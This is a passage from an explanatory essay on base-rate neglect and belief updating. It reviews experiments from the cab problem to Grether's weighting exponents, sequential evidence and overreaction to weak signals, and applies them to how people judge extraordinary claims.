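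Her more direct test kept the numbers of the cab problem and changed the story. In one version, two motors run a pumping station, and motor A has caused 85% of its past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies motor B as the cause. The base rate now describes the motors themselves instead of the traffic in a city, and the median answer from 39 people was 40%, close to the correct 41%. In another version, the injured pedestrian never saw the cab but heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The evidence then seems to be a general statistic, like the base rate, and the median answer was 48%.

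The results were less clear across all seven problems of this kind, with medians ranging from 38% to 75% and 80% still the most common answer overall. Bar-Hillel also never asked people how relevant they found the information. She relied on the reader's intuition that a motor's breakdown record seems more relevant than a city's mix of cabs. Her experiments therefore show that the story matters, but they are weaker evidence for her explanation of why.

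The third explanation is that people confuse the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with the probability of the claim given the evidence. The witness says "Green" for 80% of Green cabs, but it does not follow that 80% of the cabs he calls Green are Green. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, a survey of clinicians, notes that they often confuse a test's rate of detecting a disease with the probability that a patient who tests positive has it. *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, a trial with medical students, reports that they make the same mistake and also leave out how common the disease is.

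These are different mistakes, and we can sometimes tell them apart from the numbers. The table shows the answer someone would give to each question if they ignored the base rate, and so started from even odds, but otherwise followed Bayes' rule.

| Question | Base rate | Correct answer | Answer from even odds | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Dick an engineer? | 30% or 70% | 30% or 70% | 50% | 50% |
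| Was the cab Green? | 15% | 41% | 80% | 80% |
| Does the woman have cancer? | 1% | 7.8% | 89% | 70–80% |
| Does the Harvard patient have the disease? | 0.1% | 2% | 95% | 95% |

In the cab problem, people reach 80% whether they start from even odds or mistake the witness's accuracy for the answer. The Harvard question does not separate these mistakes either, because people can reach 95% by starting from even odds or by subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 100%. The mammography problem does separate them, because a doctor who started from even odds and used both of the test's error rates would answer 89%, while one who mistook the detection rate for the answer would say 80%. None of the physicians' answers exceeded 80%, so mistaking the detection rate for the answer fits them better. That mistake cannot explain the answers about Dick, because his description contained no number to mistake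 for the answer. Different people, or the same people in different puzzles, probably make different mistakes.

### Irrelevant clues in a theft investigation

An experiment at the University of Siena revisits the puzzle of Dick in a new form. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) told some of their 379 participants a story about thefts in a small town, where one of two suspects was guilty. Over ten rounds, participants received clues and moved a slider to show how likely they thought each suspect was to be the thief, earning more for accuracy.

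The researchers explained in advance how the computer chose the clues. In each round, the clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the real thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of mentioning neither. A clue that points to a suspect therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of that suspect's guilt, while a clue that mentions neither has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

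Participants nevertheless changed their estimates after 76% of the irrelevant clues, by 14 percentage points on average, counting no change as zero. Many moved the slider to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues had pointed towards one suspect. A second group faced the same problem with coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, where a white ball was the irrelevant signal. They changed their estimates after 64% of the white balls, by 10 points on average. A third group read the theft story, but a message saying that there was no new information replaced each irrelevant clue. They still moved the slider 62% of the time, but by only 5 points on average, and hardly ever to exactly 50%.

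The third group is the most informative, because it had the same story and statistics as the first. People who were told plainly that there was nothing new mostly kept their earlier conclusions, while those given a true but useless detail often dropped them. Albertazzi and colleagues sorted participants by the rule that best described their answers. Going back to 50% after an irrelevant clue fitted best for 37% of those who read the story with such clues, 22% of those with the urns and 9% of those who saw the plain message.

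People who chose 50% may have meant only that the clue told them nothing, while still remembering the case against the suspect. Albertazzi and colleagues tested this by looking at the estimates people gave after the next useful clue. If people had kept their old opinion in mind, these estimates should have started from it. On average, they instead fitted a fresh start from 50%. The test does not show whether people reset to 50% or judged each clue on its own without a running total, but the earlier evidence had lost its influence either way.

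Dick's description did much the same to the proportions of engineers and lawyers. In Siena, though, the participants had formed the prior themselves from evidence they had seen, so it is harder to blame the effect on a statistic that people doubted or failed to notice. Older urn experiments had conflicting results. Albertazzi and colleagues mention one in which neutral samples pulled estimates towards 50% and another in which people mostly ignored them.

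The theft experiment doesn't show that a few irrelevant details can bring a sceptic to even odds on ghosts. Nobody in it had reason to hold a prior as firm as 1 in 10,000. A person who knows nothing about the theft should say 50%, since either suspect could be guilty. The evidence was also weak, as even a lead of five clues for one suspect should move a Bayesian only from 50% to 88%.

### Koehler's reading of the experiments

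By the 1990s many psychologists took it as settled that people ignore base rates. In *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) re-examined the experiments, including the one with engineers and lawyers, and concluded that people almost always use base rates. He argued that how much they use them depends on how the task is set up and presented.

The original experiments mostly support him. Changing the proportion of engineers shifted the answers from 50% to 55%, and Bar-Hillel's motors brought the median close to the correct answer without any change in the numbers. But the shift in the engineer experiment was much too small, multiplying the odds by 1.2 instead of 5.4. The economist Benjamin (2018) reviews a much larger body of experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and finds that people underweight their priors, which is a fairer description than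 saying they ignore them.

Koehler went further and questioned whether the textbook answers are the right standard. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), one of many commentaries published with his article, found his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. In *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, Koehler replied that the commentators at least agreed that simple conclusions about a general fallacy were inappropriate, and that it was more useful to find out when people give base rates more or less weight.

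Another commentary, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), argued that the fallacy depends on tasks in which the experimenter can label one item as the base rate and the other as evidence about the case. Real situations may not come with these labels. With a few exceptions, such as Tom W., the classic experiments give the base rate as a number, next to one piece of evidence about a stranger. Participants had no earlier opinion about Jack's job or the colour of the cab, and nothing they already believed depended on the answer. The Harvard question has a prior of 1 in 1,000, low enough for an extraordinary claim, but learning that a patient is ill would not threaten anyone's view of the world.

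Someone who hears that a neighbour was healed by touch isn't given a base rate and probably already has an opinion about healers. Griffiths's students likewise brought their own doubts to the story of psychics and coin tosses. People can overlook a percentage stated in a puzzle much more easily than a lifetime of watching coins land at random.

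## How much weight people give to prior odds and to evidence

Base-rate neglect comes in degrees, and answers to puzzles as different as the cab problem and the engineers and lawyers are hard to compare. The economist David Grether introduced a common measure in 1980 that, as Benjamin recounts, many later economists have adopted. It lets people misuse each part of Bayes' rule separately:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ

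The exponent *c* is the evidence weight and *d* is the prior weight. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly. If *d* is 0, the prior odds become 1, and the person starts from 50% whatever the base rate. If *d* is 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 9 shrink to 1 to 3, so someone who hears that 10% of patients have a disease reasons as if 25% had it. A person with a *c* of 0.5 treats evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 as if the ratio were 3. Benjamin uses the exponents only to describe people's answers, without assuming that people calculate powers in their heads.

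### Estimating the exponents

Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = *c* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(prior odds)

One answer cannot determine both exponents. An answer of 80% in the cab problem fits a *c* of 1 and a *d* of 0, but it also fits a *c* of 1.63 and a *d* of 0.5. Shavit points out the same ambiguity in conservatism, since a person who moves too little from the prior may be overweighting the prior or underweighting the evidence. Researchers therefore need several problems in which the prior and the evidence vary independently.

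Most of them use containers with known contents. Ward Edwards, the psychologist who began this research in the 1960s, gave the example of two urns, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with the colours reversed. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Because the urns are equally likely to be picked, the log of the prior odds is 0 and *d* drops out. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red urn by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that most people say 70% or 80%, which corresponds to a *c* between 0.25 and 0.41.

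An experimenter can isolate *d* by keeping the evidence fixed and changing the prior, as Kahneman and Tversky did in their engineer-lawyer study. Their volunteers' odds rose by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 5.44, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.12.

When both the prior and the evidence vary, a regression finds the values of *c* and *d* that best fit all the answers. Grether used prior probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and showed people six draws from one of two known sources. He asked them only which source the draws came from, so his coefficients don't translate directly into *c* and *d*. Later experimenters mostly asked for probabilities.

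### The average estimates

Benjamin combined 16 papers in which people saw a whole sample at once and then gave a probability. He used the problems with equal priors to estimate how strongly people react to a given sample, subtracted that reaction from their answers to the other problems, and regressed the remainder on the log prior odds. For experiments in which the signals arrive one at a time, he averaged economists' published regression results.

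| Experiments | Evidence weight *c* | Prior weight *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Only one signal | 0.70 | |
| Only one signal, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | |
| Signals one at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Every average is below 1, so people typically give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. The *c* for a single signal is much higher than the *c* for whole samples because people underweight evidence more as the sample grows, as the next section explains.

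Paying participants does not seem to eliminate either error. In the paid experiments, *c* is closer to 1 but *d* is further from it. The paid and unpaid experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of payment, and the gap between 0.60 and 0.43 could be due to chance.

The 0.88 in the last row applies again each time a new signal arrives, so after four signals the original prior has an exponent of 0.88⁴, which is 0.60. That equals the exponent in the first row, although 0.88 is much milder neglect for a single signal.

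Results varied considerably around these averages. In two of the seven experiments that presented whole samples and varied the prior, people gave the prior too much weight. In the experiments that presented signals one at a time, estimates of *d* ranged from 0.51 to 1.88 and estimates of *c* from 0.25 to 1.23.

### Errors that hide each other

For years psychologists treated base-rate neglect and conservatism as rival descriptions of how people update their beliefs. Edwards and his students had found conservatism, meaning that people were too slow to change their minds. Kahneman heard Tversky lecture on this work in the late 1960s and doubted it, because he saw people jump to conclusions every day. After the two published their experiments on base rates, research with urns and chips faded, and a 1983 review called the base-rate fallacy "the antithesis of conservatism".

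Grether's equation removes the conflict because the two errors concern different terms. Suppose a person has a *c* of 0.7 and a *d* of 0.6, and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.3. If her prior is 75%, the prior and the evidence both favour the claim. Bayes' rule gives 93% and she says 84%, so she looks conservative. If her prior is 25%, it counts against the claim while the evidence supports it. Bayes' rule gives 59%, and she also says 59%, because she has given too little weight to both the evidence and the prior, and the two errors cancel. With a still lower prior, her answer would be too high, and she would appear to jump to conclusions.

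An experimenter who allows for only one of these errors will therefore mismeasure it. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) warn in *Base-Rate Neglect* that when the prior and the evidence conflict, a researcher who assumes people use the prior correctly may conclude that they overrate the evidence when they actually underrate it. Under that assumption, an answer of 80% in the cab problem implies a *c* of 2.25. Evidence for an extraordinary claim always conflicts with the prior in this way.

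People neglect priors less with urns than with the cab story. Someone with the single-signal values from the urn experiments, a *c* of 0.70 and a *d* of 0.60, would answer 48% in the cab problem. Someone with the values from paid participants, 0.86 and 0.43, would answer 61%. The median answer in Bar-Hillel's study was 80%.

### What the averages hide

Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, found base-rate neglect beyond the combination of a very low base rate and a very accurate test used in most of the famous puzzles. They varied the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate much more widely and modelled each participant separately. Participants fell into two distinct groups, one that largely ignored base rates and another that took almost perfect account of them.

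No single strategy fitted everyone best, and Stengard and colleagues found very little support for the rules of thumb that earlier researchers had proposed. The best model overall was a version of Bayes' rule with priors that were too conservative. A close second was a model in which people add the pieces of information together, giving each a weight, instead of multiplying odds. Many of Bar-Hillel's participants seem to have done something like this when they answered halfway between two witnesses. Adding and multiplying can give similar answers for ordinary probabilities, but not for extraordinary claims. Someone who takes the midpoint between a witness's 80% accuracy and the prior arrives at about 40%, whether the prior is one in a million or one in a billion.

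All these studies rely on a prior that the experimenter supplied, which participants may have doubted or remembered only vaguely. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, therefore asked people for their own priors, and for whole distributions instead of single numbers. The distribution matters because people with the same average expectation can correctly update by different amounts. Suppose two people both expect a third of the chips in a bag to be red. One thinks the bag is probably nearly all blue but may be nearly all red, and the other thinks it is a mixture with somewhat more blue. After a red chip is drawn, Bayes' rule implies that the first person should expect more than 70% of the chips to be red and the second only 43%.

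In their first experiment, 107 people saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips, with no hint of the proportions. They drew a bar chart of how probable they thought each proportion was, saw four red chips and one blue chip taken out, and drew the chart again. Howe and colleagues fitted two numbers to each person. One is an evidence weight that works like *c*. The other is a share from 0 to 1 that measures how far the second chart built on the person's own first chart, rather than on a flat one that treats all proportions as equally probable.

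Of the participants, 51% had a share below 0.1, meaning they practically discarded the prior they had just drawn, and only 18% had a share above 0.9. About half underrated the evidence. How someone treated the prior barely predicted how they treated the evidence, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

Discarding a guess about an unknown bag is hardly a serious error, and a later experiment suggests that people take a prior more seriously when they have some grounds for it. One group drew their own priors as before, and another received a chart that matched the average prior from the first experiment. Among those who drew their own, 44% practically ignored the prior and 23% used it almost fully. Among those given the chart, 26% practically ignored it and 41% used it almost fully. The chart was presented as coming from an earlier participant, so people who only half trusted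 it had good reason to use it only in part.

### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

People usually hear about telepathy or ghosts over many years, in separate stories. Benjamin and colleagues model how base-rate neglect affects beliefs when evidence arrives this way. In their model, people read each new piece of evidence correctly but underweight what they believed before it. The posterior after one piece is the prior for the next, so each piece gets full weight when it is new and less with every piece that follows. The most recent evidence therefore counts most. Beliefs also never settle, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence comes in.

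The effect is large even when *d* is close to 1. Benjamin's averages for signals that arrive one at a time are a *d* of 0.88 and a *c* of 0.53. Suppose a person with those values sees beads drawn from a box that is either 60% or 40% blue. Their confidence that the box is mostly blue would never pass about 86%, however many blue beads came out in a row.

Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, tested these predictions with hidden boxes of blue and green beads. Participants knew that one colour made up 90%, 60% or 51% of the beads, but not which colour it was. They saw eight beads, one at a time, and gave an estimate before the first bead and after each one. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. The sequences came in pairs that showed the same beads in opposite orders, which would make no difference to a Bayesian's final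 estimate.

The 151 participants in the first study ended up more confident in the right box when most of the informative beads came late. As they became surer, they also reacted less to beads that agreed with what they already believed. Both patterns follow from a prior weight below 1, and people with lower fitted weights showed them more strongly. The second study found the same patterns.

Ashinoff and colleagues also gave participants the Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire that measures how inclined people are to unusual beliefs. In the first study, scores had no relation to prior weight, but few participants scored high, so the researchers screened people in advance for the second study. In that study, the 34 people with high scores gave less weight to the prior odds than the 57 with low scores, and the correlation between score and prior weight across all 116 participants was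 −0.25.

This is the most direct link so far between a laboratory measure of *d* and strange beliefs outside the laboratory, but it is modest. The two groups did not differ clearly in how much the order of the beads affected them, so the finding depends on the fitted exponent. The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of the effect. People who underweight their priors may pick up odd beliefs more easily because they give each new story so much weight, or people with odd beliefs may approach such tasks differently.

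Ashinoff and colleagues also offer an explanation that would make the neglect reasonable. A person who remembers her earlier estimate only roughly is right to rely on it less, just as she would rely less on a blurred instrument reading. They found some support for this explanation, since people whose answers were more erratic also gave less weight to the prior.

### When support weakens a belief

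Benjamin and colleagues draw a stranger conclusion from their model. Each time evidence arrives, a person pulls the prior odds towards even and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. If the evidence favours something she already strongly believes, but only weakly, the pull towards even can be the larger of the two. Her belief then falls after good news, whenever

likelihood ratio < (prior odds)¹⁻ᵈ

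Someone who is 90% sure has prior odds of 9. If her *d* is 0.6, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.4 just to stay at 90%. Benjamin and colleagues call this the moderation effect. They derive from it that a persuader whose audience is already convinced may do better to withhold mildly favourable evidence.

They find signs of the effect in an experiment that Dale Griffin and Tversky published in 1992. Participants learned that one of two sources was 90% likely to be the right one. That source produced a certain signal 60% of the time, and the other 40%. Participants then learned how many of ten draws had shown the signal.

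| Draws with the signal | Likelihood ratio | Bayes' rule | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 2.25 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 of 10 | 5.1 | 98% | 85% |

When six or seven signals supported a belief with a 90% prior, participants' median answer was still below 90%. It passed 90% only with eight or more. But participants received the prior and the signals together, so perhaps none of them was ever 90% sure. Benjamin's review describes a cleaner case, a 1977 experiment by Troutman and Shanteau. After two white beads, participants gave the box those beads favoured an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then made a "draw" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. Merely asking people to update seems to have slightly weakened their belief.

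The same model can raise a disbeliever's belief in a claim after evidence against it. Suppose a sceptic gives telepathy a probability of 1 in 10,000 and reads about a failed experiment, a result half as probable if telepathy is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, her probability falls to 1 in 20,000. Under the model with a *d* of 0.6, it rises to 1 in 500. Further failures of the same kind would raise it towards 15%, where it would level off. With a *d* of 0.88, it would level off at about 0.3%, still some 30 times her starting probability.

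A sceptic seems unlikely to gradually come to believe in telepathy by reading about its failures. So either people give firm beliefs a weight much closer to 1 than they give to numbers in an experiment, or they do not reopen a settled question every time they hear about it.

### A claim with odds of one in a million

Suppose that a claim has prior odds of one in a million and someone receives evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In base-10 logarithms the prior odds are −6 and the likelihood ratio is 3, so Grether's equation becomes

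log(posterior odds) = 3*c* − 6*d*

An exact Bayesian gets log odds of −3, or a probability of 0.1%. Someone who gives the evidence a weight *c* of 0.8 and the prior odds a weight *d* of 0.6 gets −1.2, or about 6%. If *d* is 0.4, the two terms cancel and the probability is 50%. That is 500 times the Bayesian's probability, even though this person underweights the evidence.

| Source of the weights | *c* | *d* | Posterior probability |
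|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Illustration | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Illustration | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Whole sample at once, paid | 0.38 | 0.43 | 3.5% |
| Only one signal | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Only one signal, paid | 0.86 | 0.43 | 50% |
| Signals one at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.02% |

The last five rows all use Benjamin's averages. The single-signal rows use the *d* from experiments with whole samples, because he gives no separate figure for single signals. Depending on the row, people would be expected to be five times too sceptical, to be exactly right by coincidence, or to give about a 50% chance to a claim that is 99.9% likely to be false.

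The answers vary so widely because the logarithm of the prior odds is so far from zero. Benjamin's estimate of 0.60 for *d* has a standard error of 0.066. An error of twice that size changes the posterior odds by about a quarter in the cab problem, but here it multiplies or divides them by six.

The estimates also come from experiments with priors much less extreme than those for extraordinary claims. Grether's priors ran from 1/3 to 2/3, or −0.3 to 0.3 in base-10 log odds. A prior of 90% is about 0.95 on that scale. Some researchers have tried the cab problem with only 1% Green cabs, about −2, and still found base-rate neglect. A prior of one in a million is −6, so applying the estimates there means extrapolating to many times the range over which researchers fitted them.

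It is also unclear whether the line is straight. In Howe and colleagues' model, people mix their prior with a flat one (50% for a yes-or-no claim) instead of applying an exponent to it. The next table shows the prior a person would effectively use under each rule, with the mixture chosen to match a *d* of 0.6 at a prior of 1 in 3.

| Actual prior | Exponent of 0.6 | 62% own prior, 38% flat |
|---|---|---|
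| 1 in 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 19% |

The two rules are very hard to distinguish in an experiment with moderate priors, but at a prior of one in a million they differ by a factor of several hundred. Under the mixture rule, someone who gave 99% weight to her own prior would still reach a probability of 83% after the evidence, because the remaining 1% is far larger than that prior.

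An average exponent is also a poor guide if people fall into the two groups that Stengard and colleagues found. Suppose everyone reads the evidence correctly, but 40% of people ignore the prior and 60% use it fully. Their average *d* is 0.6, and a person with that weight would give the claim a 20% probability. But 40% of these people would be almost certain of the claim, and the rest would give it a 0.1% probability.

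The result also depends on how the evidence is divided. Ten separate stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of slightly more than 1,000. Under the weights for signals that come one at a time, they would raise the claim's probability to 16%, compared with 0.02% for a single report with the same combined ratio. Most of that rise occurs because the prior loses weight with each story, so even ten worthless stories, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would raise the probability to 2%.

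The uncertainty about *d* also affects estimates of people's priors. Griffiths's estimate that his students' prior for psychic powers was about 1 in 2,500 assumes that both exponents are 1. A student with a *d* of 0.6 and a prior of 1 in 460,000 would have given the same answers.

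## Strong evidence, weak evidence and very small probabilities

Grether's equation gives each person a single evidence weight, which implies that someone who underrates a fingerprint underrates a rumour to the same degree. People do not seem to weigh evidence so uniformly. This matters for extraordinary claims because the evidence for them tends to be either very strong or very weak. A laboratory result can have an enormous likelihood ratio, at least when the alternative explanation is chance, while each of the many ghost stories people hear at parties has a ratio barely above 1.

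### Knowing the direction but not the distance

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, the economists Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. In their first experiment, a computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. One deck held more spades and the other more diamonds, so the card's suit was evidence of which deck it came from. The 500 participants, recruited through Prolific, stated how likely each deck was. Across the 12 rounds, the researchers varied how uneven the suits were, so that a card's likelihood ratio ranged from about 1.02 to about 20. Each deck held 337 or 1,665 cards, numbers chosen so that participants could not easily work out percentages.

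Nearly everyone changed their estimate in the right direction. But if strength is measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments with a single symmetric signal had never used a ratio below 1.5, which helps explain why Benjamin found underinference almost everywhere in his review.

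Augenblick and colleagues explain this with a person who can tell which way evidence points but has only a rough idea of how far it should move her. Because she knows that her estimate is rough, she shifts it towards the strength that evidence usually has. If she had no idea at all of the strength, she would treat every piece of evidence as average, and so go too far on a rumour and not far enough on a fingerprint. In the version they fitted to the data,

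perceived strength = *k* × (true strength)^β

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, *k* was 0.88 and β was 0.76. Both would be 1 for an exact Bayesian. The rougher a person's estimates, the lower β should be. The data bear this out, since the distortion was larger in people whose answers were more erratic, in people who scored lower on a short reasoning test, and in the early rounds.

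If this rule held for evidence of any strength, the posterior it gave would depend heavily on how the evidence was divided up. The table shows the rule's results for evidence with a total likelihood ratio of 1,000 and a claim with prior odds of one in a million. The correct posterior is 0.1% in every row.

| How the evidence arrives | Ratio of each piece | Total ratio as perceived | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
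| 1 piece | 1,000 | 46 | 0.005% |
| 10 pieces | 2 | 770 | 0.08% |
| 100 pieces | 1.07 | 100,000 | 9% |

These figures assume that people give the prior its full weight, so this effect adds to the one in which each new story reduces the prior's weight. The first and last rows are doubtful, though. The single piece of evidence in the first row is far stronger than any card in the experiment. The last row assumes that people judge each scrap separately, but Augenblick and colleagues found that participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength.

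People may also seek out the weak evidence they overrate. When participants could pay to see cards, they bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence, given what the cards were worth.

A second experiment tested whether the pattern depends on starting from even odds. Another 500 people saw two, three or four decks, only one of them green, so the prior for green was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. They again overrated weak cards and underrated strong ones. They also gave the prior nearly its full weight, with estimates of *d* between 0.94 and 0.98, far above Benjamin's averages of 0.43 and 0.60. The design may have helped, because people could see how many decks there were and that only one was green. Base-rate neglect did appear with strong cards but not with weak ones, which matters for extraordinary claims because only strong evidence could justify believing them.

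Card decks are a strange thing to reason about, so the third experiment asked 500 basketball fans about games. They learned the score, the time left and each team's actual chance of winning at that moment, then revised that chance after each of four shots, made or missed. Early in a game, a basket is weak evidence of who will win, but near the end it is strong evidence. Compared with estimates from historical games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the right weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

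Betting markets show much the same pattern. Augenblick and colleagues examined over 5 million prices from about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, using a test that compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Prices moved too much early in games and too little near the end. In basketball the change came around the end of the third quarter, as it had among the fans. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index also moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired. A market price is not one person's belief, so these data don't show how any one bettor reasons, but they make it hard to dismiss the card results as a quirk of arithmetic puzzles.

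### When a huge surprise should count for less

Underrating a card that gives strong evidence is a mistake, because anyone can work out its strength from the decks. Everyday reports rarely come with a likelihood ratio, and sometimes the size of the claimed effect is itself a reason to doubt the report. If a friend says a herbal tea eased her headache, the tea may well have some effect, but if she says it cured her blindness, her word starts to look like a poor guide to what the tea does.

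Graeber, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Huge If True*, work out this logic for company earnings. When a firm earns more than analysts expected, investors know that the firm is worth more, but not how much more. The return they should expect equals the surprise times an unknown multiplier. They also know roughly how large returns usually are. If earnings beat the forecast by 1% of the share price, a large multiplier is quite possible. If they beat it by 100%, a large multiplier would imply an absurd rise in the firm's value, so the multiplier is probably small and the earnings figure means less than it seems to. For returns that follow a bell curve, and a particular spread of possible multipliers, the best estimate is

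expected return = *A* × *m* × *s* / √(1 + κ*m*²*s*² / 2σ²)

Here *s* is the surprise, *m* is the typical multiplier, σ is the typical size of returns, κ measures how unsure the investor is about the multiplier, and *A* is a number slightly above 1 that depends on κ. Suppose *m* is 10, σ is 5% and κ is 1, which makes *A* about 1.13.

| Surprise, as a share of the price | Expected return | Return divided by surprise |
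|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 1% | 6.5% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.8 |
| 100% | 8.0% | 0.08 |

Beyond a certain point, bigger news has almost no further effect on this investor, and that is not an error. Hanson's listener discounted every reported disaster by the same proportion because the sizes of disasters follow a power law. This investor discounts larger claims by a larger proportion, as a listener would with reports of very tall men, because huge returns are much rarer than they would be under a power law.

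An investor who is less certain about the multiplier is more sensitive to small surprises and less sensitive to large ones. Graeber and colleagues tested this on 896 American adults who had accounts with trading platforms. Each read short articles about five real firms that were about to report earnings, along with a randomly chosen earnings figure, and forecast how much the share price would change that day. About half also had to read irrelevant company history and answer within 40 seconds. This raised their sensitivity to small surprises by about a quarter and lowered their sensitivity over the full range by about a quarter.

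Hurried people may have relied on the statement that the firm had beaten or missed its forecast. Under the theory, an investor who knew nothing about the multiplier would also react only to the direction of the news, so the experiment can't distinguish careful inference about the multiplier from a shortcut that resembles it.

Market data give some support to the idea that the response is reasonable. Across 224,350 earnings announcements between 1984 and 2023, share prices of firms that were harder to value reacted more to small surprises and less to large ones. If these reactions had been errors, prices should have corrected later, but Graeber and colleagues found no sign of that.

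The two accounts differ in what people use to judge the strength of evidence. Basketball fans judge a basket's importance from the clock, which is separate from the basket itself, while Graeber's investors have only the size of the surprise to go on. Reports of extraordinary events are often like the investors' case, since a listener who hears of a man levitating has little besides the oddity of the story to judge the evidence by. Someone who barely reacts to a spectacular report may therefore be reasoning well, for much the same reason that a rare message from a sibling's phone deserves suspicion.

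### Uncertain answers and vivid explanations

People can also be unsure of their own reasoning. In experiments on risky choices, updating and economic forecasts, Enke and Graeber's *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023) measured how sure people were that they had made the best decision they could. Those who were less sure gave answers that depended less on the actual probabilities and were closer to an intermediate option. According to VoxEU's *Cognitive uncertainty*, a summary for general readers, answers about balls and urns bunch towards 50%, and so do people's estimates of inflation rates and stock market returns.

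A small pull toward 50% has a large effect on a tiny probability. Suppose the correct posterior for a claim is 0.1%, but someone starts at 50% and moves only nine-tenths of the way to it. She would say about 5%, which is about 50 times too high.

But she may be drawn towards her prior instead of 50%, which is how Augenblick and colleagues describe the people in Enke and Graeber's theory. The two descriptions agree in an experiment with two equally likely urns, because the prior is 50%. For an extraordinary claim with a prior of one in a million, an unsure person who falls back on her prior will be too sceptical, while one who falls back on 50% will be far too credulous.

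Some people seem to fall back on exactly 50%. Albertazzi and colleagues considered whether this kind of uncertainty explained why some participants in their theft story returned to even odds after an irrelevant clue. They note that it can explain why answers drift towards the middle, but not why so many were exactly 50%, and they had not measured how unsure people were.

What people attend to also affects how much they update. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose that people who face many possible explanations concentrate on the one most typical of what they have seen. In their example, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. The price of a good one rises 70% of the time and that of a bad one 30% of the time, so a rise should increase the probability that the asset is good from 50% to 70%. If there are also three middling types, whose prices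 rise 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and all five types are equally likely, a rise should increase the probability of the good type only from 20% to 28%. Someone who thinks mainly of the good type will give it a much higher probability.

In their experiments, people estimated which of several bags of coloured balls a ball had come from. With two bags, they typically reacted too little to the evidence, as in most earlier research. With three equally likely bags, the majority reacted too much, and the overreaction grew steadily as the number of bags rose to 11. Base-rate neglect cannot be the cause, because ignoring the priors makes no difference when they are all equal. People also overreacted more when the middling bags, which drew less attention, were the probable ones.

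Extraordinary explanations seem likely to benefit when people favour the explanation that best fits the evidence. Footsteps in an empty house could come from pipes, a cat, the wind or a neighbour, but none of these usually sounds like footsteps. A ghost that walks at night would produce them every time. The ghost therefore fits the evidence best, even though the ordinary causes, which people rarely list, are together much more probable. This extrapolates from the experiments by Ba and colleagues, whose participants did not have to consider a bag that they thought could not exist.

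They also found that when one possibility started out more likely than another, people overreacted to signals that favoured the unlikely one and underreacted to signals that favoured the likely one. Evidence for an extraordinary claim always favours the unlikely possibility. But people would make the same errors if they gave the prior too little weight, so this finding supports the role of attention less strongly than the finding about the number of bags does.

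### Two reports of a rare thing

Suppose a claim has a prior of 1%, and each of two independent reports would, alone, raise it to 10%. Together they raise it to 55%. Each report takes the odds from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9, which multiplies them by 11, so the two together multiply them by 121 and the odds become 121 to 99. The general rule for two independent reports is

combined odds = (odds after the first alone × odds after the second alone) / prior odds

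Both figures in the numerator already include the prior, so dividing by the prior keeps it from being counted twice. Dividing by a tiny prior makes the result very large.

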